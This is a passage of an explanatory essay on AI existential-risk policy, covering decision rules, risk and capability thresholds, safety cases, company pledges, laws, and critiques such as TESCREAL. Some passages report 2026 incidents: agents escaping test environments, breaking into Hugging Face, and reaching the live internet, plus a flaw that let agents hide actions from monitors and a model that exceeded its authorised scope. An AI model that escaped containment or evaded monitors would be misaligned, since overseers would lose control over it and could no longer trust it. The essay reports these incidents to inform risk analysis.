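Maximin, a rule known for extreme caution, compares only the worst outcomes. The worst outcome is again extinction either way, so the regulator should license the dangerous training and save the 10 million lives. Licensing is also the choice if the regulator instead compares the highest *risk* under each option, which is 10% with licensing and 14% with halting. But if the regulator leaves out the last situation because rivals seem certain to stop, the highest risk with halting falls to 2%, and the regulator should halt. The decision therefore depends on which situations the regulator chooses to list, however unlikely they are.

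A strong precautionary principle would forbid any action that might cause a catastrophe until someone proves it safe. The regulator could not license the training, but it could not halt it either, because a halt might lead to the 14% risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Most decisions carry risks on every side, so the principle seems to give guidance only when people overlook some of them.

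Sunstein nevertheless defends a narrower form of precaution for catastrophes. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he argues that maximin can be reasonable when the worst outcome is disastrous, nobody can assign probabilities, and avoiding that outcome does not require giving up too much. If other developers were sure to stop, this would be a good argument for halting, since an eighth of a point is a small sacrifice for removing up to eight points of risk. But maximin cannot settle the choice when both options might end in catastrophe.

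Another rule, minimax regret, is to minimise the greatest possible regret, meaning the difference between the option chosen and the best one available in the same situation. A regulator who licenses the training might regret nearly 8 points of avoidable risk, and one who halts it might regret just over 4, so halting is better under this rule. Under maximin, the same figures favour licensing.

Whether halting has the higher expected value depends on the missing probabilities. If there is a 20% chance that the system is dangerous, halting is better when the chance that other developers would stop too is above about 39%. The regulator only needs to know whether that chance is likely to be above or below 39%.

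Analysts use robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, to find better options as well as to choose between existing ones. They run a policy through hundreds of simulated futures, find out when it fails, change it and try again. Here they would notice that halting does badly only when a less careful developer takes over. An obvious improvement is to halt if inspectors can confirm that others have stopped, and license the training if they cannot. With perfect inspectors, the risk in the two dangerous situations would be 2% if others stop and 10% if they do not. If the inspectors were wrong a quarter of the time, the risk would be 4% when others stop, still lower than the 10% from licensing, and 11% when they do not, still lower than the 14% from halting.

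This is the most useful approach discussed here, because a regulator can use it to find out what to work on, in this case inspection. It still requires some judgement about probability, since someone has to decide which futures to simulate and how badly a policy may perform in one of them before it is unacceptable. Mengesha presents the method as a way to ask which trade-offs people are willing to make, and those who fear AI will answer differently from those who fear falling behind.

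The regulator could also try to keep its options open. This seems to favor a halt, which can end after two years, whereas nobody can recall an AI system that has copied itself across the internet. But a lead lost to a less careful developer may be just as hard to recover. Training the system but keeping it contained would preserve both the lead and the option not to release the system. That works only if the containment holds, and the escapes from test environments in 2026 are a reason to doubt that it would.

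### Resilience as a policy

Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of existential risk as a basis for policy and offer an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies need time to turn them into useful products, and people and institutions need time to change how they work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, so society should have time to notice problems and respond.

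Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it when predictions fail. Governments could protect whistleblowers, strengthen defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and require developers to report incidents. These measures are useful whether AI turns out to be ordinary or extremely dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that would confine powerful AI to a few approved developers. If AI is a normal technology, such policies concentrate power and leave everyone relying on a few systems, so a single failure does more damage.

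Events in 2026 weaken the part of this argument that relies on slow adoption. AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any hospital or bank had to decide whether to use them. This suggests that AI systems can become dangerous to outsiders faster than institutions adapt. Defenders of the essay can reply that this was a familiar kind of security failure, which put nobody's survival at risk and gave developers and governments a warning they could act on. Both readings are reasonable, and together they support strict security around tests even if products spread slowly.

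A more basic objection is that humanity cannot recover from extinction. Resilience can stop a small disaster from becoming a large one, and the accumulative catastrophes Kasirzadeh describes are a good reason to want it. But if a single system could overpower humanity before anyone reacted, the only defence would be not to build it or to keep it under control. The disagreement about restrictions is therefore partly about how likely such a catastrophe is, and a preference for resilience does not settle that.

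Prevention is not enough on its own either. A safeguard that works 99% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 separate uses. Mengesha argues that AI companies have planned much more carefully for preventing a disaster than for responding to one. Their safety policies specify what each company will do when its own tests reveal a danger, but not how companies, cloud providers and governments would act together. In one of his examples, a model copies itself out of a laboratory but fails to improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is.

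He proposes a public registry of such scenarios. Each organisation would file a plan stating what conditions would make it act, what it would do and what resources it would commit. It might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when those conditions were met. Countries already have comparable duties under the International Health Regulations, which require them to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time.

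Companies have little reason to pay for this voluntarily, because they bear the costs and everyone shares the benefits. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which players could avoid a catastrophe if together they contributed enough money. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. If AI developers filed their plans publicly, each could see what the others had promised to do, though they still would not know where the danger begins.

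## From risk analysis to limits on AI development

AI developers who publish emergency plans still have to decide how much risk to accept. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants often decide this with a risk threshold, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which replace the probability with something testers can measure, such as how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. A developer can then argue in a safety case that a particular system stays within the limit.

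### How an estimate becomes a rule

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains how a risk threshold can help to set a capability threshold. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build a risk model, which traces the ways an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, and work out how capable a system could become before the risk exceeded the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and developers whose systems pass it have to add safeguards before they continue.

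Here is a simplified example with invented figures. Suppose a regulator will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that terrorists use a model to carry out a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Analysts expect 50 groups to try each year, and expect the developer's safeguards to stop 90% of them. Each of the other five groups must complete five stages, from planning the attack to releasing the pathogen. If each group has a probability *p* of completing each stage with the model's help, and no chance without it, the expected number of attacks per year is 5*p*⁵, which is below 1 in 1,000 if *p* is below about 18%. So the regulator can set the capability threshold at 18% and test how often novices complete each stage.

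The analysts could easily be wrong about the number of groups, but this would not change the threshold much. With ten times as many groups it would be 11%, and with a tenth as many it would be 29%. That is a good reason to use capability thresholds when estimates of risk are poor. The test results have to be accurate, though, because an increase in *p* from 18% to 29% makes an attack ten times as likely. The formula also assumes that all groups are equally capable. If some are much more skilled than others, the risk is higher than the average score suggests.

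Before a model is ready to test, a regulator can look at how much computing power its developer will use to train it. Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, but computing power is a very rough guide to how dangerous a particular model will be. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use a compute threshold only to pick out models for closer examination.

They also think companies should not rely on capability thresholds alone. In 2024, companies mostly asked whether an ability *could* cause a disaster, without estimating how likely this was. A company doing this may accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. Risk thresholds can express both dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths. These thresholds also make it harder for a company to learn how large a risk is and then decide that it is acceptable.

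The main objection is that the estimates are unreliable, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to make them low. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that different assessors estimate each stage of an attack, making it harder for any one assessor to skew the overall estimate. For now, they recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. This is sensible, but it also lets a company disregard an estimate it dislikes.

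### How much risk other industries accept

Regulators elsewhere have put figures on acceptable risk, and Koessler and colleagues collect several of them.

| Activity and harm | Limit |
|---|---|
| US aircraft: a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear plants: death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
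| Many industries: death of an individual | 1 in a million per year |
| Various industries: an accident that kills 1,000 people | Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 billion per year |

Koessler and colleagues propose no figure for AI, but existing forecasts can be roughly compared with the British nuclear limits. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, if spread evenly over the years, is about 1 in 20,000 per year for each person. That risk falls between the two limits, so if the nuclear rules applied to AI, developers would have to keep reducing it until the cost of doing so was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The AI experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600 per year, which would be unacceptable under the same rules, whatever the cost of reducing it.

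This comparison favors AI because it considers each person's risk separately, whereas extinction would kill everyone at once. Suppose a regulator accepts a 1 in a million yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, or 0.001 expected deaths a year. For an accident that kills 8 billion people, the same limit on expected deaths would allow a yearly probability of only about 1 in 8 trillion. The superforecasters' estimate is about 400 million times higher. A regulator who applied this limit would have to ban any AI that carried even a very small risk of extinction.

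The limit should arguably be looser if the benefits of AI are greater than those of other dangerous activities. Maritime regulators have tried to account for benefits by calculating aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths and applying it to shipping. They measured benefits by company revenue, which would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI. At the other extreme, in Bostrom's timing models, which count longer lives as a benefit, launching superintelligence is sometimes the better choice even at a risk of about 20%. Copying a figure from another industry therefore doesn't avoid disagreements about value, because that figure already reflects a judgement about what the activity is worth.

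Regulators also have to decide whether to limit each developer's risk or the total from all developers. If ten developers are each allowed to add a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, people face a total risk of about 1 in 100 per year. US regulators faced a similar choice with rocket launches. They once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, such as explosive debris and toxic gas, but replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A shared limit for AI would be harder to apply, because someone would have to divide it between competing companies. Without a shared limit, though, each company might excuse its own recklessness by pointing to the risks its competitors were taking.

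### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Suppose the developer in the biological weapons example has a new model that scores 25%, above the threshold of 18%. To keep the risk within the limit, its safeguards would have to stop about 98% of the groups instead of 90%. The safety case would need evidence that they could, so the developer might hire experts to act as terrorists and try to get dangerous help from the model. If 150 independent attempts all failed, the developer could be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of such attempts would succeed. This would be reassuring only if the experts were as skilled and persistent as real terrorists.

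Rarer failures take many more tests to rule out. Showing with the same confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in a million attempts would take about 3 million attempts without a failure. Aircraft engineers cannot directly test a limit of one failure in a billion flight-hours, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Instead, they test parts separately and calculate how often several will fail together. AI developers have less relevant evidence from the past, because a more capable model may behave in ways that earlier ones did not.

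OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But OpenAI treats a full safety case, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration. By November it had introduced an early form of the practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

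OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, such as cutting models off from the internet and monitoring what they do. If three layers each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in 1,000 times. But a model that hides its aims might get past several layers in the same way, which could raise the chance of all three failing to nearly 10%. OpenAI therefore also measures how easy a model is to monitor. A monitor can catch a model cheating much more easily if the model writes down its intention to cheat as it reasons.

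Outside reviewers can find weaknesses that a developer has missed. In a pilot review, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its main safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs. A regulator could reasonably refuse to accept a safety case until someone had checked them.

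### Which way policy should move

Thresholds require agreement on at least one number. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) look for conclusions that people with very different values could accept without such agreement. They start from whatever policy a person already favours and ask how the special circumstances of superintelligence should change it. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. Here the points are the policies people already favour and the arrows are the recommended changes, which may go in much the same direction even when the starting points differ.

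People disagree about how much governments should redistribute wealth. With the 2018 population, giving everyone in the world $40,000 a year would have cost about $300 trillion, more than twice what the world produced that year. If AI made the world economy 50 to 75 times larger, the same payment would take only 5% of world output. Someone who opposes high taxes today might accept that, so both supporters and opponents of redistribution have reason to favour it more than they do now.

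Bostrom and colleagues derive twelve criteria in this way, and group them under four headings.

| Heading | What policy should aim for |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Safe superintelligence, with benefits that arrive soon; AI that behaves as intended; drastic measures to stabilise the world if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe; a transition without chaos or conflict |
| Allocation | A share of the benefits for everyone exposed to the risk; at least a tiny fraction of a vast new wealth for widely acceptable causes; no needless upheaval in who holds wealth and power |
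| Population | No mistreatment of digital minds; coordinated decisions about creating new beings |
| Process | Decision-makers with wisdom and technical understanding; the ability to act quickly, or to slow AI down enough for institutions to keep up; laws and norms that can adapt |

The criterion about sharing benefits is based on fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share in the danger from superintelligence, so Bostrom and colleagues think she should also share in the rewards. Nobody could compensate her after human extinction, which is a reason to arrange her share in advance.

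The criterion about creating new beings is partly a response to the danger that easily copied digital minds could outnumber human voters. A democracy would have to deny some of these minds an equal vote, limit how many of them people could create, or give the most power to whoever could afford the most copies. Bostrom and colleagues do not choose between these options, but conclude that a society should have a policy before copying starts.

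The approach is less helpful when the criteria conflict. A pause in AI development might improve safety but delay the benefits, and the list includes both concerns. Bostrom and colleagues give no weights for comparing them, so two people could accept all twelve criteria and still disagree about the pause. Bostrom and colleagues also say that the list is incomplete, which leads one reader to wonder, in the LessWrong post *Notes on policy desiderata for superintelligent AI*, how many of the important criteria it includes. The list is most useful for finding what a proposal omits. For instance, a safety case for a model might not address who will benefit from the model or whether it can suffer.

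### From a worldwide ban to company rules

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. They call for a worldwide ban on developing it. If they are right about the probability, the deaths of the 8 billion people alive today would justify the ban, even without counting future generations. Someone who puts the risk at 5% might also support a ban, but would have to consider what people would lose and how likely the ban is to work.

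Even a ban needs a threshold, because the chips that train AI have other uses. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making it illegal to keep more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A limit this low makes sense if nobody knows how much computing power is safe. It would also cover many harmless projects, so a government would need to be very worried about AI to enforce it.

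In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower AI progress. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and countries to cooperate. His reasoning resembles that of the models of optimal delay. On 30 November he proposed legislation on the pace of development, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

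A few hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. They want a limit on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and that limit could rise as safeguards improve. They also want companies to prove that their safeguards are good enough each time a model is about to pass a capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reported that Altman and Brockman think even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people could not understand it.

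Altman and Brockman would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests to decide when a model reaches a threshold. A perplexity of 10 means that the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain for the model as a choice between ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores from different companies are hard to compare. One reason is that companies divide text into pieces of different lengths. If two models each give a sentence a probability of 1 in 10,000, they predict it equally well, but the model that divides it into four pieces has a perplexity of 10 and the model that divides it into two has a perplexity of 100.

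Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, without getting any closer to the threshold. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores because they come from its internal code. These are serious problems for a rule meant to bind rivals who do not trust one another, so the rule would have to rely heavily on the other tests. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

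AI companies' existing policies rely on tests for particular abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Companies can agree to such tests without agreeing on the probability of extinction. But the tests treat each danger separately, and Mengesha points out that dangers can combine, for example when a cyberattack disables the safety systems of a biological laboratory. He compares AI with nuclear power, where countries share a standard scale for classifying accidents, so they do not have to argue about terms during an emergency. Nuclear regulators built such arrangements over decades, and he thinks AI companies and governments will need similar ones before the first disaster.

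### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer then has to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act gives no figure for acceptable risk, so developers and regulators still have to decide how much reduction is enough. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

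A California law passed in 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. They must also explain how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to pass an independent audit. To count as catastrophic under the law, a risk must be a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The law gives no probability, so companies have to interpret how likely such an incident must be. The three bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models would go further, because officials could overrule a company that judged its own model safe.

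### Whether the limits bound anyone in 2026

At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Mengesha says their policies firmly commit them to halt or withhold a model if the required safeguards are missing. This is out of date for Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

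Anthropic's change is defensible if a pause would only let a less careful company take the lead. But it loosens the company's limit when competition is strongest, which is when developers have the most reason to take risks. Anthropic later delayed the initial training of its new frontier models by six weeks. According to InfoCom, the company said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. So a company may slow down without a binding pledge, but outsiders cannot count on it.

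OpenAI's thresholds had a more visible effect. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its policy. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching this level did not prevent the model's release, which began within days, but it led OpenAI to strengthen safeguards and restrict Astra's cyber abilities.

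This is how capability thresholds normally work, and it is reasonable if the precautions are good enough. But OpenAI wrote the rule, tested the model and judged the precautions itself. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was also rewriting its policy as Astra approached the limit. The new monitoring added an overhead of about 20% in computing power, so the changes were more than symbolic. Even so, a company that can change a limit as its model approaches it is less constrained than an airline or a nuclear operator.

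In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some reached the live internet, and others communicated with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It now trains frontier models without live internet access.

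OpenAI also shelved a planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI said in November that it held models back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

These decisions are evidence that a company will sometimes accept delay and expense for safety. They are weaker evidence for thresholds, because an actual escape led to the September pause and poor test results led to the shelving of the later model. No regulator decided when OpenAI could resume. Altman and Brockman say that the pause put the company at a competitive disadvantage, and that they made such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. This is a good argument for common rules enforced by someone other than the companies.

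### The dangers that decision-makers had in mind

OpenAI first justified slowing down by pointing to more immediate dangers. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, mentions the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level. The September pause was also meant to contain existing models. By November the company was speaking of an existential danger. It said it would rather never build superintelligence than do so in a way that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future", according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

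The laws mainly address nearer-term harm. Under California's law, a catastrophe can involve as few as 51 people, and the EU's systemic risks include damage to public health and fundamental rights. Both laws also take some account of loss of control. California's definition covers a model that evades its developer's control, and the preamble to the EU Act mentions models that copy themselves.

In many cases, the reason given for a policy makes little difference to the policy itself. People who fear cyberattacks and people who fear extinction both have reason to prevent AI agents from escaping onto the internet. The two groups disagree when a safeguard is expensive and the nearer harm is modest, since only those who fear extinction may think it worthwhile. Tests for cyberattacks and escape attempts also miss some existential dangers. A perfectly obedient model could pass all of them and still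 contribute to a permanent dictatorship or to gradual human disempowerment.

In September 2024, the members of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations alongside a wider agreement called the Pact for the Future. The declaration commits governments in principle to consider the interests of people who do not yet exist, but it is not legally binding and sets no limit on AI. There is little evidence that it has changed any decision about AI. The UN's scientific panel on AI came from the Global Digital Compact, another part of the same agreement, and AI companies cited security failures, dangerous abilities and the possible loss of human control as reasons for their decisions in 2026. A government could give the declaration some practical force by requiring developers to cover permanent harms, such as lock-in, in their safety cases.

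## Who decides, and on whose values

AI companies wrote most of these limits themselves, and a small group of researchers and donors supplied many of the ideas behind them. Critics object that both groups are deciding for everyone else, based on values most people may not share.

### Values inside the definitions

The most detailed criticism comes from Cremer and Kemp (2024), who study existential risk themselves. In *Democratising Risk*, they argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field since Bostrom's first papers. This approach combines total utilitarianism and strong longtermism with transhumanism, the view that ways of living beyond present human limits are worth exploring.

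Bostrom's 2013 paper counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity permanently fails to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible productivity and control over nature. By this standard, if people lived fairly and sustainably on Earth for another billion years without major technological progress, their future would belong in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree.

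Ord defines existential risk only in terms of humanity's "potential". He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "long reflection" on what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can protect humanity's potential without first deciding what it includes. An asteroid strike threatens nearly every future that anyone wants, but a slowdown in technology looks like a danger to a transhumanist and a safeguard to someone else.

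They also argue that the field is unrepresentative. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. Research centres cluster around Oxford, Cambridge and San Francisco, and a few very rich donors provide much of the money. The field's concerns have nevertheless reached governments. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that a speech to the European Parliament echoed the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction, and that Bengio later chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for AI.

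Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual moral view may be correct, but they think it is risky to rely on one such view when nobody knows which is right. Prevention can be justified without one. Shulman and Thornley justify substantial spending on prevention by counting only living Americans, and almost any moral theory condemns the death of 8 billion people. Cremer and Kemp's criticism applies much more strongly to policies that depend on the value of astronomical numbers of future lives.

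Cremer and Kemp also criticise the field's methods. Researchers often list hazards and ask whether each could kill everyone, whereas climate scientists also examine how exposed and vulnerable people are, and what harm the response might do. For example, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth may look fairly safe on its own. But if a war stopped the spraying for years, temperatures would rise very quickly, and the war and the warming together could be catastrophic.

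### Would wider participation lead to better decisions?

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their moral assumptions and to study the probability of extinction separately from the ethics of it. They also want the field to recruit people from more varied backgrounds and to put its policy recommendations to citizens' assemblies. They expect such assemblies to reject extreme proposals, such as sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny increase in the chance of settling space.

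They also cite research suggesting that diverse groups solve problems better than uniform ones. But size alone does not make a group accurate. If each of 101 people has a 55% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. With a 45% chance each, that falls to about 16%. Members of an assembly asked whether a monitor can catch a deceptive AI model could easily be wrong more often than right unless they heard good evidence.

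Citizens have a stronger claim than AI specialists to decide how much risk is worth accepting for faster medical progress, because expertise in AI does not settle that question. It would be sensible for specialists to estimate the risks and for citizens to judge the trade-offs. These tasks overlap, however, because specialists make value judgments when they choose which harms to estimate. Voters may also neglect foreigners and future generations, who have no vote.

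### From dangerous technology to surveillance

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) shows how an argument about risk can lead to drastic political conclusions. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can uninvent it.

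Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" proposes that if technological progress continues, humanity will eventually gain abilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop every individual from doing harm, no authority can make all states cooperate, and some people would cause mass destruction if they could.

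Bostrom's clearest example is "easy nukes", weapons of mass destruction that individuals could make. If one adult in a million would use such a weapon, that is about 6,000 people worldwide, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss six. Bostrom therefore considers constant surveillance of everyone, with each person wearing a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones. Some form of global governance would also be necessary, because one country that refused to take part could endanger all the others. He also describes other dangers, such as a weapon that lets a country destroy its rivals without fear of retaliation.

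Cremer and Kemp reply that such powers could create the kind of dystopia that the field wants to prevent. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and its provisions became a basis for today's surveillance network. The nuclear threat led the country to give the president sole power to launch a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency powers had more deaths, even after accounting for the disasters' severity. The armies, technology companies and powerful states that create many of the dangers would often run the surveillance.

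Bostrom acknowledges the danger of totalitarianism, and he presents his argument as one reason for surveillance, to be weighed against other considerations. But he writes that in some scenarios the surveillance system would have to be in place before the dangerous technology exists. People would then be accepting a risk of tyranny to guard against a technology that might never be invented.

His own definitions make this harder to justify. He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. Humanity could probably recover from that, but it might never recover from a surveillance state that AI helped to enforce. Suppose surveillance would prevent a 20% chance of devastation, and humanity would never recover from one such event in twenty. Surveillance would then remove one percentage point of existential risk. If it had more than a 1% chance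 of becoming a permanent tyranny, it would add more existential risk than it removed.

Cremer and Kemp would rather ban dangerous technologies than monitor everyone who might misuse them. They point to a 1976 convention against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research in that area. But bans also need enforcement. Brennan objects in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that a moratorium on AI research would probably depend on some threat of military force.

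How intrusive enforcement has to be depends on the technology. As long as training the most capable AI requires large data centres, inspectors can monitor those sites and leave private homes alone. If someone could build dangerous AI on a home computer, enforcing a ban would mean monitoring homes, as it would if nuclear weapons were easy to make. That is a reason to set up narrow controls on chips and data centres while such controls can still work, with legal limits on what information inspectors may collect.

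### The charge of ideology

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, and Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist, make a broader accusation about what they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope for space settlement and new kinds of minds, singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and rationalists try to reason and decide better.

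*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces a paper by Torres and Gebru. They trace the values behind the race to build AGI to the eugenics movement, and argue that developers use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They would prefer well-scoped systems built for particular purposes.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about AGI help keep investors interested because they are too far in the future to check now. Investors who claim to be protecting humanity can also present extreme risk-taking as a duty. The argument explains how such beliefs could serve companies' interests, but the paper is theoretical and does not measure how much they affect investment or regulation.

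Brennan replies that the acronym groups people who disagree about almost everything that matters for policy. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives. They share some assumptions, including that AI will transform the future, much as Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real dispute is factual. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will prioritize it, while someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change.

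Brennan is right that the origins of an idea do not determine whether it is true. Torres and Gebru could be right about eugenics, and the risk of extinction could still be 3%. But the dispute is also about values, because how much a person values future lives affects how much they would sacrifice to reduce that risk. The charge of ideology also applies better to some developers than to their critics, because a developer who believes that AGI could bring utopia or extinction has a convenient reason to build it first.

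The critics also have a vision of the future. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared texts by Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, by Andreessen and by DAIR. MIRI wants international control of AI, Andreessen wants to free it from regulation, and DAIR wants marginalised communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each story makes some policies seem unavoidable and hides others. They studied only one text from each camp, so their comparison is only a sketch of these positions.

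### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics complain that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, most in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about existential risk from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated AI's possible effects.

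As intended, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter point on a five-point scale. The next table shows how the headlines changed people's views of *immediate* harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
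| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, these numbers would be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The effect also disappeared when they repeated the experiment with 4,800 new participants. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

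This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or job losses, at least in the short term. It is much weaker evidence about governments and funders, which have limited budgets and time. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), makes the same distinction and treats the effect on institutions as an open question.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at institutions and found little support for the complaint. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and organisations that work on AI ethics continued to receive funding. These examples show that present harms still got attention, but not whether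 they would have got more if nobody had mentioned extinction. (One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.)

The two concerns can also support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms from AI can make other existential risks worse, as in the accumulative catastrophes Kasirzadeh describes. An official with this view would fund some of the same work as someone who cared only about today's misinformation.

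Warnings of extinction may not be the best way to win support for regulation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raised more concern than warnings of extinction. Several of them work for campaigning organisations, so they have practical experience but also an interest in the result.

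### What the public thinks

If citizens are to have more say, the stability of their opinions matters. In the British study of Parfit's two wars (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), fewer than a quarter of people thought the final step to extinction made the greater difference. Other groups answered different versions of the question. More than two in five considered extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, or when the victims were zebras. About half did so after a reminder of the long-term consequences, and about three-quarters when told that survival would lead to a much better world.

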